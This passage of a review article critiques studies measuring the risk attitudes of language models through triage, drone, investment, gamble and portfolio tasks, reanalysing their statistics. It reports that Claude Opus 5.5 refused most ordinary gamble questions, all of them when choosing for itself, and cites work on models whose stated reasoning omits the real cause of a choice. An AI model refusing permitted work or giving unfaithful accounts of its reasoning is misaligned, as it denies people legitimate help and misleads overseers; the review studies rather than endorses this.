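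Even so, the agreement among the five models is probably not due to chance. The chi-square approximation is poor for so few models, and here it understates the evidence against chance. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, so if the rankings were unrelated, the chance that the other two tasks would both repeat the first task's order is 1/120 × 1/120, or 1 in 14,400. The researchers could have left out any of the six models, which raises the chance of finding five that match to at most 6 in 14,400, or 1 in 2,400.

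The exclusion is a bigger problem for the claim that models in general have consistent risk attitudes. The researchers left out Grok 4 because its risk attitude reversed between tasks, which is evidence against that claim. They could have excluded it for being erratic within tasks, but that rule might also have removed Qwen3-Max, whose navigation ratings varied twice as much as Grok 4's. Someone who chose Grok 4 to fly a drone because it was the most cautious model in triage and investment would have chosen the boldest of the six models at navigation. Six models are too few to say how common such exceptions are.

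The models' ranking by risk sensitivity changed across tasks. A model that reacted strongly to perceived danger in one task might react only moderately in another. The researchers suggest that sensitivity depends partly on the task, for instance on how far apart the categories are. This resembles what Weber and colleagues found about the weight students gave to perceived risk.

### How rating habits can look like risk attitudes

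The attitude score describes what a model does at a given danger rating, so it depends on how the model uses the rating scale. The prompts label only the two ends of the scale, so one model might rate a moderately ill patient 50 while another rates the same patient 70.

Suppose two models put every patient in the same triage category, but model B's danger ratings are always 20 points higher.

| Invented patient | Model A's rating | Model B's rating | Category from both models |
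| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sprained wrist | 10 | 30 | 4 |
| Abdominal pain | 30 | 50 | 3 |
| Chest pain | 50 | 70 | 2 |
| Not breathing | 70 | 90 | 1 |

At a rating of 50, model A chooses category 2 and model B chooses category 3. Model B therefore looks bolder, even though both would treat every patient the same way. The effect on the score can be large. Shifting the curve of the invented model from earlier by 20 points raises its attitude score from 2.59 to 3.25, even though it still does the same thing in every situation.

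If model B also rates winds and markets 20 points higher, it will look bolder in all three tasks. Suppose six models act identically in every situation, but each has its own habit of giving higher or lower ratings. Their attitude scores would put them in the same order in every task, so W would be 1.00. The calculation showing that luck is unlikely doesn't rule this out, because rating habits would persist from task to task just as a risk attitude would.

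Model B really is bolder than model A if its higher ratings mean that it expects more danger, because it still acts the same way. Sun and colleagues intend the score to capture this tolerance for danger. But a rating of 70 doesn't correspond to any particular probability of harm, so the experiment provides no way to distinguish a model that expects more harm from one that uses bigger numbers.

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI misrepresents medical risk terms* describes a test in which researchers at Vanderbilt Health gave four commercial models 800 questions written as if by patients. When the models put a number on "rare", it averaged as much as 4% of people, whereas the European Commission's threshold is 0.1%. Models can therefore depart from an official scale, but the test doesn't show whether each model departs from it in the same direction in medicine, navigation and finance.

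To find out whether rating habits matter, researchers could ask the models for the probability of a definite event, such as the patient needing a ventilator within the hour, and check the answers against what happens. They could also ignore the ratings and compare what the models do in identical situations. This would again mix up a model's perception of danger with its attitude toward it, but if the models kept the same order, rating habits couldn't explain that order. The original researchers have published the data from individual trials, so others could try the second approach without running new experiments.

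### Problems with the individual tasks

In triage and investment the model gives its rating before or along with its decision, but in navigation it gives the rating afterwards, so its own flying can affect the rating. A bold pilot that hits many walls may conclude that the environment was dangerous, and the analysis then records bold flying in great danger. A careful pilot may fly smoothly over the same grid and conclude that it was safe, which the analysis records as careful flying in mild danger. Both results exaggerate the difference between the pilots. A model that flew straight ahead could also justify that choice afterwards by rating the flight as safe, which would make it look less bold than it was.

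The model does rate the danger numerically at every step of the flight, and using those ratings would have avoided this problem. However, the researchers interpret the ratings as estimates of the wind and don't analyse them in this study.

The strategy index is also questionable. The wind blows only left and right, so moving up or down can't correct for it and is mainly useful for getting around walls. Such a move can be cautious, for example if it takes the drone out of a row where the wind might push it into a wall, but a high index could just as well come from a map with many walls or from a model that gets lost easily. The index also leaves out moves to the left, which do counteract a push to the right.

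Another problem in all three tasks is that the researchers compute the area under each curve from a rating of 0 to a rating of 100, whatever ratings the model gave. Suppose the invented model with a score of 2.59 had only given ratings between 60 and 80. About 86% of its score would then come from ratings it never gave, where the curve's height depends on the assumed S-shape rather than on any decisions. The curve also includes only the categories that the model used. If a model was given only mild cases and used only categories 4 and 5, its curve would stay above 4 even at a rating of 100. The model would look reckless even though it was never tested on a dying patient. Averaging over the range of ratings that all the models gave would avoid much of this.

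In triage, a model's choice of category may depend more on its use of a protocol than on its attitude to risk. The Emergency Severity Index defines its categories, and a nurse who puts a patient with failing lungs in category 1 is applying a definition. The line between categories 3, 4 and 5 depends on how many resources a stable patient needs, such as blood tests or scans, rather than on how much danger the patient is in. A model that applies this rule would put a patient who is in little danger but needs several tests in category 3, while a model that treats the scale as a ranking of danger would choose category 5 and appear more willing to take risks.

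A model that follows the triage protocol perfectly can look cautious without being risk-averse, because the task penalizes underestimating a patient's urgency more heavily than overestimating it. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of being critically ill, and the model loses 10 points for missing a critical case and 1 point for raising an unnecessary alarm. Treating the case as routine has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, while raising the alarm has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 points, so a risk-neutral model would raise the alarm. None of the three tasks has a point on its scale that marks risk neutrality, so the scores can show that one model is more cautious than another but not that either is risk-averse.

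The investment task doesn't measure how much the model expects to gain from each asset. The researchers list a single expected growth rate for all three assets, so the volatile asset offers hardly any extra reward in the simulation. But the models have to infer this from 60 noisy prices. A model that assumes volatile assets have higher returns, as they often do in real markets, has a reason to buy them even if it dislikes risk. Weber and colleagues included both expected benefit and perceived risk in the equation they fitted for students, but the curve used here includes only perceived risk. A model that buys the volatile asset because it expects a higher return would therefore get the same score as one that buys it because it is more willing to take risks.

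These problems make the agreement between tasks harder to interpret. If the navigation index largely measures detours around walls, it is surprising that five models keep their order in that task. The three scores all use a danger rating from 0 to 100, so rating habits could explain the agreement even if the actions in the three tasks have little in common. Grok 4's reversal also doesn't prove that its attitude changes with the domain. It could be a side effect of rating the flight afterwards, or of unstable ratings. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a version of the navigation task with a better index and ratings given before the flight.

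### Models compared with people

The people in the study ranged from very cautious to very bold, while the six models fell in a narrow band near the human average. Sun and colleagues think this is because training on human feedback pulls models toward a consensus about how much risk is acceptable.

Part of the difference comes from sample size, because six results almost always cover a narrower range than a hundred from the same population. If scores follow a bell curve, six span about 2.5 standard deviations on average, and a hundred span about 5. So even if the models varied as much as people do, we would expect their range to be only about half as wide. People also had at most 15 minutes per task, too little to triage 100 patients. Fitting curves to fewer trials makes the scores noisier and therefore more spread out. Comparing the two groups' standard deviations, after correcting for this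 noise, would be fairer.

In the later University of Florida article, however, Du says that people vary a great deal in their attitudes to risk and that the group found similarly big variation among models. The article concerns the paper *Benchmarking Risk Attitudes of Large Language Models*, due at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2026. Du says that each model's attitude was again consistent across drone, investment and triage tasks. Experts also read the models' decision logs without knowing which model had produced them and ranked the logs by riskiness. These rankings could be a useful check on the attitude score because they don't depend on the models' own danger ratings. But Du reports a significant gap in perception, and his colleague Sumit Jha says that people often misjudge how much risk a model will take.

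The July paper doesn't report how people's scores correlate between tasks, which would be the most informative comparison with the models. All 100 participants did all three tasks, and the researchers say the human data were meant partly as a basis for comparing stability across domains, but they report only how widely people's scores are spread. If people's correlations between drone flying, triage and investment were as low as those between the money tasks in Basel and Berlin, the agreement among five models would be unusual and would need an explanation specific to models. If the correlations were 0.8 or 0.9, the method itself would more likely be creating the agreement, for instance because some people give high ratings to everything.

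## A battery of gambles and realistic scenarios

In the drone, triage and investment tasks, no point marked risk neutrality, and scores depended on how each model used a danger scale. Experiments with stated odds avoid both problems. Mikaelson and colleagues offered nine models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with an even chance of a better or a worse outcome. A risk-neutral model should switch between the two when the sure amount is close to the gamble's expected value. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2.

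Several of the newest models switched near the expected value almost everywhere, while Opus 5 was often much more cautious. The researchers think that newer models look consistent because they calculate the expected value and act on it, rather than because they have a deep-seated attitude to risk. This explains many of the results, but not those for gambles with large sums of money.

### Changes of wording and format

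The basic question offers a choice between a gamble that pays 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount that ranges from 5 to 15 tokens. To test stability, the researchers reworded the question in 37 ways that kept its content, for example in legal jargon or in the style of a detective film. In about 30 other versions, they added a sentence, such as a remark that it is a Tuesday. They also changed the order of the options, the format of the answer, and whether the model saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time.

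The table shows how much the certainty equivalent varied, in tokens, for three of the nine models and for Grok 4.6 from xAI. The first column is the standard deviation across repeats of the same question. The other columns give the largest difference between versions, leaving out the most variable fifth of the rewrites and added sentences.

| Model | Repeats | Rewrites | Added sentence | Option order | Amounts together or apart | Answer format |
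| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Higher numbers mean less stability, so Opus 5 is by far the least stable of the four. The paper's text calls it "substantially more stable than the other models", the opposite of what the table shows.

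A model could reasonably respond to some of the added sentences, such as those stating that tokens convert to compute credits or have no use. But the order of the options shouldn't matter, and changing it moved Opus 5's certainty equivalent by almost a full token.

The researchers also gave the basic gamble to fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. The newer ones were generally more stable and closer to risk neutrality. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, where 9.5 is neutral. The trend was less steady among the smaller models. The smallest GPT-5.4 model had a certainty equivalent of only 7.06, but every size of GPT-5.6 was within half a token of neutrality.

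Early models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the sure amounts at once or wrote out their reasoning before answering. Both conditions make it easier to calculate the expected value and compare it with the sure amount. This is the researchers' first evidence that calculation produces the stability.

### Gambles from $10 to $10 million

In another experiment, each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The table shows the approximate risk premium, as a percentage of expected value, for the six models whose results the paper describes. Positive numbers indicate caution.

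| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |
| Qwen3-8B | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |

At the top of the range, Sonnet 5 treats a sure $7.6 million as equal to an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Someone who tested it with small sums and then gave it a large portfolio would find it much more cautious than expected.

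A model's premium can rise with the stakes even if its preferences are consistent. Suppose a person with $100,000 in savings values their total wealth on a logarithmic curve, which flattens faster than the square root. Their premium on these gambles would be practically zero at $10, about 1% at $10,000, 6% at $100,000 and 13% at $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol has no savings, but its premiums follow roughly this pattern. The premiums of 5% and 10% at $10 don't fit this pattern, because a few dollars hardly change anyone's wealth.

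Miscalculation is an unlikely explanation too, since the prompt states the gamble's expected value. Having that value may be why Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B look so risk-neutral here. On a separate set of plain dollar gambles worth only $4 to $200, Llama became more cautious as the amounts grew, and Qwen took every sure amount when the gamble's outcomes were furthest apart.

Mikaelson and colleagues aren't sure why the four frontier models become more cautious. The models may be reproducing a pattern from human experiments, where people tend to be more cautious when more money is at stake. Training for harmlessness may also contribute, since the December 2025 version of *AI as Decision-Maker* links such training to greater risk aversion.

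### Choosing for a person or another AI

The researchers then returned to the gamble for 20 tokens and varied who would receive them. The model chose for itself, a person or another AI system. When it chose for someone else, it had to estimate their preferences. The table gives the certainty equivalents in tokens.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
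| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

Five of the nine models (Kimi, Opus, GLM, Gemini and Llama) were more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves, by more than statistical noise. Llama's result is the least convincing because it stays between 9.5 and 10.5 tokens for all three recipients. A risk-neutral model could also fall in that range, so Llama may only have changed how it breaks ties at exactly 10.

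The shifts for Kimi, GLM and Opus are larger than one token, but they may reflect beliefs about other people's attitudes to risk. An adviser who is indifferent to risk but thinks that most clients dislike it will choose the sure 8 tokens for a client. Researchers could test this explanation by telling the model that a particular client doesn't mind risk and checking whether it still chooses the sure tokens.

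The researchers next told the models that the tokens had consequences. For an AI recipient, more tokens meant either more processor cores or stronger steering of its future answers toward helpful behaviour. For a person, each token was worth $10. After correction for multiple comparisons, 20 of the 42 usable comparisons showed a reliable shift, 18 of them toward caution. When the tokens were its own, Opus 5's certainty equivalent fell by 0.51 if they determined cores and by 1.06 if they determined steering. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't respond to any of the consequences.

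Wherever cores and steering had clearly different effects, steering produced more caution. This caution is hard to interpret as an attitude to risk, because more steering isn't obviously better for the recipient. A model that assigns little value to very strong steering has a reason to choose a moderate guaranteed amount over a gamble.

The largest change in circumstances replaced worthless tokens for the model itself with money for a person. It made seven models more cautious, by between 0.27 tokens (Sonnet) and 1.42 (Kimi). Mikaelson and colleagues split this change into two steps, first changing the recipient and then adding a consequence. For Gemini, the steps are 0.39 and 0.67 tokens, which add up to the total of 1.06. The two steps must add up to the total whatever the model does, because the second begins where the first ends. Such sums therefore don't support Mikaelson and colleagues'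 interpretation that recipient and consequence act independently.

A real test would keep the consequence the same and vary the recipient. The processor cores allow this test, and for Opus the effects of recipient and consequence interact. Opus is 0.37 tokens more cautious for itself than for another AI when the tokens have no use, but this difference disappears when the tokens determine processor cores.

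### Separating a scenario from its numbers

The thirteen vignettes put the same kind of choice into a realistic setting. Six concern people and cover medicine, pension investment, farming, a subway extension, schools and wildlife. In the medical one, a policymaker chooses between a treatment that gives patients a certain number of extra years on average and one that gives 15 years to half of them and 2 to the rest. In the other seven, the model is an AI system whose computing speed, user ratings, energy, data, tools, autonomy or number of users is at stake.

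A model might be more cautious in medicine than in education just because the medical outcomes are further apart. The researchers therefore measured how each model responds to numbers alone. They used sixteen dollar gambles with no story attached, combining expected values of $4, $20, $100 and $200 with four degrees of spread. They define the spread s as half the distance between the two outcomes divided by the expected value. For each model they then fitted a baseline:

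predicted position = a + b·s + c·s² + d·log(EV) + e·s·log(EV)

The position is the certainty equivalent on the scale from 0 to 1 on which 0.5 is neutral, and EV is the expected value. They kept the terms with c and e only when these improved the fit enough. The effect of a scenario is what remains after subtracting the prediction:

scenario effect = observed position − predicted position

In the autonomy vignette, for example, the gamble lets the AI system make either 80 or 10 of every 100 decisions without human review. The expected value is 45, and s is 35/45, or about 0.78. For a plain gamble with these numbers, Opus 5's baseline gives a position of roughly 0.43, which corresponds to a certainty equivalent of about 40 decisions. The scenario effect was −0.44, so Opus 5's position in the vignette was about 0 and its certainty equivalent was about 10, the gamble's worst outcome. In one answer,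 it chose a guaranteed 14 decisions over the gamble.

The researchers count an effect only if its confidence interval lies more than half a price-list step from zero. By this standard, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro differed from their baselines only in the pension scenario, where they were more cautious. The paper reports in one place that no scenario affected Sonnet 5 and in another that the pension scenario did. Opus 5 became more cautious in nine of the thirteen vignettes, especially when its own autonomy, number of users, energy or computing speed was at stake.

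Opus was more cautious for people than for itself, even though it stayed within 0.04 of its baseline in all eight conditions with tokens. Its certainty equivalent for the token gamble was 9.1 tokens for itself and 8.0 for a person, compared with a baseline of about 0.44, or 8.9 tokens. Both are close to the baseline because one token is only 0.05 on this scale.

The autonomy result may not reflect risk aversion. When Opus explained its choice of 14 decisions, it wrote that it didn't value independence for its own sake and that errors in the riskier framework were a warning sign. If more autonomy isn't better, even a chooser who doesn't mind uncertainty has no reason to maximize it. The clinic's surplus doses raise the same problem.

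In the pension scenario, a fund manager chooses between a steady annual return and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year for a decade. Over ten years, money multiplies by 3.11 at 12% and by 1.22 at 2%. The average is 2.16, which is equivalent to a steady return of 8.0%. A manager who maximizes the fund's expected final value would therefore turn down a sure 7%, the return the researchers treat as neutral. The models that accepted 5.5% were thus even more cautious than they appear on the paper's measure.

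The baseline also treats this scenario, which is about the retirement savings of public school teachers, as a gamble worth about $7 because the number in the prompt is 7. Large sums alone make GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash more cautious, so their caution about pensions may be a response to the amount of money rather than to investment as a domain. Duties to retirees and the hardship that a shortfall would cause also came up often in the models' responses. Repeating the scenario with a small personal account would help separate these explanations.

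Subtracting the baseline can also make a neutral model look risk-seeking. Llama is cautious with plain dollar gambles, which serve as the baseline, but it is within 0.05 of neutrality in 20 of the 21 conditions with tokens or vignettes. All 21 are above the baseline, 15 of them clearly, so after subtraction every condition appears to encourage gambling. A gamble without a story isn't necessarily a neutral starting point, because according to the researchers, Llama's written reasoning shows that it assumes a risk attitude, sometimes a cautious one, when no decision-maker is named.

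No model was clearly cautious in some conditions and clearly risk-seeking in others. This limited consistency resembles that of the students who were put off by perceived risk in every domain, but to different degrees. The result is most informative for Opus and Kimi, which were clearly cautious in most conditions. Several other models stayed so close to risk-neutral that they were unlikely to show a clear reversal.

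The study reports no correlation across models, so it doesn't show whether models that are more cautious in one domain are also more cautious in another. The researchers plot the vignette results without tabulating them, but they give numbers for the plain gambles. We can rank the eight models that have baselines by their caution on the widest $4 gamble and by their caution with a person's tokens. Kendall's tau-b between these rankings is 0.33, a value that chance often produces with eight models. Several models are also too close together for their order to mean much.

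### Whether newer models just follow expected value

The researchers gave the same battery to an older model from each of seven families. The table shows how many of the 21 conditions moved each model from its baseline. The row for Llama, Kimi and GLM is the total minus the counts for the other families.

| Family | Older model | Newer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet (4 and 5) | 11 | 0 or 1 |
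| GPT (4o and 5.6 Sol) | 10 | 1 |
| Gemini (2.5 Pro and 3.8 Flash) | 13 | 1 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and V4 Pro) | 5 | 1 |
| Llama, Kimi and GLM together | 26 | 39 or 40 |
| All seven families | 65 of 131 usable | 43 of 141 usable |

The change is large in four families, but the other three moved in the opposite direction. This is partly because Llama 4 Maverick and GLM-5.2 are more cautious than their predecessors on plain gambles, which widens the gap between their choices on those gambles and their behaviour in the scenarios.

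To find out why models depart from expected value, the researchers analysed the written explanations for all 13,538 answers in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value. The answers came from the vignettes and from the token gambles with money attached. Two language models from outside the seven families classified each explanation without being told which model wrote it. A third model settled most of their disagreements.

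Older models could generally do the arithmetic. When models chose the option with the lower expected value, most had still stated the expected value at least 93% of the time. The exceptions were GPT-5.6 Sol (62%), GPT-4o (52%) and Llama 3.3 (31%). Miscalculation accounted for at most 5% of any model's departures from expected value, except in the GLM family, where it reached 11%. According to the explanations, older models more often let the circumstances of the scenario override the numbers.

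When models did choose the option with the higher expected value, the newer model in all seven families was also more likely to give an explanation that ignored the scenario completely. The share of such explanations rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that newer models have become more likely to act on expected value, rather than having learned to calculate it.

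If that is right, a model can give matching answers about tokens, crops and schools because the arithmetic is the same in each case. The researchers distinguish this from a deep attitude to risk. But a lasting tendency to follow expected value in many situations could itself count as a disposition, risk neutrality. It would be useful for predicting what a model will do, though not for ranking models.

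This evidence is limited because a written explanation may not give the real cause of a choice, as the researchers acknowledge. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a model that had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, but its reasoning left out the cause. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a test of 12 open-weight models in which the rate of faithful reasoning ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Agreement between the two classifying models shows only that they interpreted an explanation the same way, so it doesn't establish that the explanation was true.

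The choices themselves provide better evidence. On the plain gambles, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash switched at the first sure amount below the expected value on every list, as a model that calculates would. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) reports an independent experiment that also supports the explanation without relying on what the models wrote. It compared the choices of 20 models with those of an imaginary chooser who always maximizes expected payoff. The correlations were 0.86 to 1 for leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and below 0.5 for leading conversational models. Comparisons between versions of the same open-weight model suggested that training in mathematical reasoning causes the difference. However, the experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, so it covers a narrow range of decisions.

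The results with large sums contradict the simplest version of the explanation, that models just follow expected value. A model that did so would have no premium at $10 million, especially when the prompt states the expected value. Yet Sonnet 5, which stays near its baseline in practically every scenario, has a premium of 24%. The researchers agree that near-perfect stability on small gambles doesn't prove that a model follows expected value in general. The vignettes may look consistent partly because their numbers are small. Their expected values, as written in the prompts, run from 4 to 115, so the battery contains little that resembles a $10 million gamble.

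### Stable answers without expected value

A model's choices can also be very stable even if it ignores expected value. Suppose a city has to close a bridge if its safety score falls below 40. One maintenance plan guarantees a score of 45, and another gives an even chance of 90 or 30. The second plan has an expected score of 60, but a model that refuses to risk a closure will choose the first. It will make the same choice if the guaranteed score is 42 or 55, regardless of how the question is worded.

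Mikaelson and colleagues tried three scenarios in which a low outcome triggers a stated consequence, such as a bridge closure or the seizure of a bank. Rewording them shifted the certainty equivalent by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewording shifted it by 0.15 to 0.24 in three comparable scenarios where the low outcome was just a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips. The models' certainty equivalents were far from the expected value in both kinds of scenario.

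The researchers tentatively suggest that answers are stable when a model settles on a single rule, whether that is to maximize the expected amount or never to cross a threshold. When a scenario states no consequence, the model has to decide each time whether to maximize the quantity or be careful, and small changes in wording can affect that decision. In some scenarios, such as the farming one, most of the instability came from adding a sentence that told the model to maximize the quantity.

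As in the triage task, the careful choice doesn't have to come from risk aversion. If closing the bridge does as much harm as losing 100 points, the riskier plan is worth only 60 − 0.5 × 100 = 10 points on average, and a risk-neutral city would choose the guaranteed 45.

### Claude Opus 5.5's refusals

The researchers also gave the full battery to Claude Opus 5.5, but excluded its results from the analysis because so many of its calls ended in a refusal. The refusal rate was 100% when the model chose for itself, even when the tokens had no use. It was 69% when the model chose for a person with no consequence attached, and lower when the tokens were worth money. The rate was 70% in vignettes about AI systems and 33% in vignettes about people. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 had no refusals in about 18,000 calls each.

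Refusals depended heavily on the order of the options. In the autonomy scenario, 89% of calls ended in a refusal when the gamble came first, but only 1% did when the sure option came first. Refusals also reached 33% for one of the plain gambles, which had no story. The researchers think the wording, rather than the decision itself, triggered the refusals. They couldn't investigate further because the safety filter returns a refusal code without a reason.

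The paper nevertheless describes Opus 5.5 as more extremely risk-averse than Opus 5. The refusals don't support this, because refusing to answer isn't choosing the sure amount. Analysing only the remaining answers wouldn't solve the problem. In the autonomy scenario, about 90% of those answers would come from prompts that list the sure option first, so any effect of order on the choice would distort the result. Refusals can bias other comparisons between models in similar ways.

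### What the battery leaves out

Every gamble in the study has even odds, but many safety decisions involve a very small chance of disaster. A model that is neutral about a coin flip may not be neutral about a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. The study also always states the odds. When Ge and colleagues replaced the odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, all the leading models moved further from expected value, and the conversational models moved much more than the reasoning models.

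The token gambles involve only gains, but models can respond differently when outcomes are described as losses. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models on high-stakes decisions and found that all of them changed their advice when the description changed from gains to losses. On average, they recommended more risk when the prompt described losses. Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models hardly responded to such changes in simple gambles, so the description may affect a model's advice even if it doesn't affect the model's choices in abstract bets.

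The choices are also hypothetical. The researchers didn't try to convince the models that anyone would deliver the tokens, and they take no position on whether a model treats any of the tasks as real. They also didn't test models as agents that carry out a series of actions. They say answers about lotteries aren't guaranteed to predict such behaviour, and they plan to study whether the risk profiles predict actions such as cheating on a task to get a higher score.

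## Financial tasks across many models, and the effect of further training

Some studies cover more models than Mikaelson and colleagues did, but they stay almost entirely within finance. The largest compares 50 models. Within each of its money tasks, the models' ranking stays similar when the stakes change, but the ranking differs greatly from one task to another.

Researchers have also changed models' risk attitudes through further training, which tests more directly whether risk attitudes in different tasks share a cause. In one study, training models on lotteries changed their financial risk-taking much more than their willingness to take other kinds of risk.

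### Fifty models and five measures

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, began with 30 models. The December 2025 version of their study, *AI as Decision-Maker*, covers 50, from tiny open-weight models to GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and o1-preview. The researchers put five questions to each model 100 times:

- Label: are you risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving?
- Self-rating: how willing are you to take risks in general, from 0 to 10?
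- Risky bet: how much of $10 would you bet, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much?
- List of gambles: which of six even-odds gambles would you choose? They run from a certain $28 (A, scored 1) to $2 or $70 (F, scored 6).
- Index fund: how much of $100 would you put into a stock index fund rather than a Treasury bond, on a scale from 0 to 10?

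The first two questions don't mention a domain, and the other three are about money. Answers varied widely between models. Gemma 2 2B never bet anything, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet bet $9.56 on average.

The researchers conclude that each model has a "remarkably stable" risk persona, partly because the models stay in roughly the same order when the stakes are 10 or 100 times higher. For the index fund, the original ranking accounts for 73% of the variation in the ranking at 10 times the stakes and 95% at 100 times. The figures are 46% and 51% for the risky bet, and 64% and 45% for the list of gambles. These percentages correspond to correlations of 0.67 to 0.97.

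This shows that the answers are fairly stable, but the tasks hardly differ. The index fund question changes only in the size of the endowment, and the answer is always a score from 0 to 10, so asking it three times is closer to repeating one test than to giving three different ones. We also can't tell from rankings whether all the models become more cautious as the stakes rise.

The other reason is that models' labels predict their answers to the other questions. A model that always calls itself risk-loving rates itself 3.8 points higher and bets $83 more than one that always calls itself risk-neutral. The bet is an average over endowments of $10, $100 and $1,000, so $83 is roughly 23% of the average endowment. A model that always calls itself risk-averse rates itself 1.3 points lower than the risk-neutral one, puts 1.7 points less into the index fund, and chooses a gamble 0.4 steps safer.

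These are five of eight possible comparisons, and two of the five are significant only at the 10% level. The remaining three of the eight are indistinguishable from zero. For instance, we can't reliably predict how much a model bets from its calling itself risk-averse, or which gamble it picks from its calling itself risk-loving. So the labels carry some information, but they don't behave like positions on a single scale of caution.

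### Different money tasks rank the models differently

The table gives the correlations between tasks across all 50 models. *AI as Decision-Maker* doesn't report these correlations, so we calculated them from the average answers it publishes.

| | Self-rating | Risky bet | List of gambles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky bet | 0.08 | | |
| List of gambles | 0.04 | −0.06 | |
| Index fund | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

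The average correlation is 0.14. With 50 models, unrelated tasks would produce a correlation beyond ±0.28 about one time in twenty, and only the correlation between the risky bet and the index fund is beyond that range. Even on those two tasks, RakutenAI-7B bets only $1 of its $10, less than almost any other model, but its score of 8 for the index fund is the second highest. Zephyr-7B calls itself risk-averse 99% of the time but also has the highest self-rating for taking risks.

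These correlations are about as low as those between people's choices in the Basel and Berlin laboratory tasks. Random variation may explain part of the human result, because people played each game only a few times, but it can't explain much of the models' result. If a model's bets have a standard deviation of $2, its average over 100 answers has a standard error of about $0.20, while the averages of different models have a standard deviation of about $2.10. The averages are therefore precise, and the correlations are low because the tasks mostly measure different things.

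Some of the disagreement could come from flaws in the questions, such as the ambiguous wording of the risky bet. If the winnings come on top of the stake, each dollar bet gains 0.33 × 2.50 − 0.67 ≈ $0.16 on average, so a risk-neutral model should bet everything. If the $2.50 includes the stake, each dollar loses about $0.18, and the same model should bet nothing. OpenAI's o1-preview bet $4.10 on average with a standard deviation of $4.85, which is close to the largest possible for that average, so it must have bet nearly everything or nearly nothing each time. Perhaps it was switching between the two readings, in which case the average doesn't reflect moderate caution.

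The data also contain a possible error: Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B have identical averages and standard deviations in three tasks, which looks like a copying mistake. However, one such pair can't account for correlations this low across 50 models. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones that mostly follow expected value might be more consistent across tasks.

### Choosing between portfolios

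Buchanan and Foster tested fewer models but estimated each one's risk aversion more carefully. Twelve models chose between pairs of portfolios with expected returns of 2% to 18% and standard deviations of 10% to 55%. The researchers assume that a model values a portfolio as

value = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and β is risk aversion. A risk-neutral model has a β of zero. Suppose one portfolio returns 8% with a standard deviation of 20%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. With a β of 0.003, their values are about 6.6 and 7.9, so the model prefers the riskier portfolio. With a β of 0.007, the values are about 4.8 and 2.4, and it prefers the safer one.

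The table shows each model's β and its results on two checks. In the first check, the two options are the same portfolio. The score is 1 if the model picks each option half the time and 0 if it always picks the same one. The second check adds a third portfolio that is worse than both others. The score is 1 if the odds of picking one original portfolio over the other don't change, and 0.5 if they triple or fall to one-third.

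| Developer | Model | β | Identical options | Worse option added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 8B | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 14B | 0.003 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.004 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.005 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Google | Gemma 4 31B | 0.004 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
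| Google | Gemma 2 9B | 0.008 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.005 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.009 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Mistral AI | Ministral 3 8B | 0.011 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
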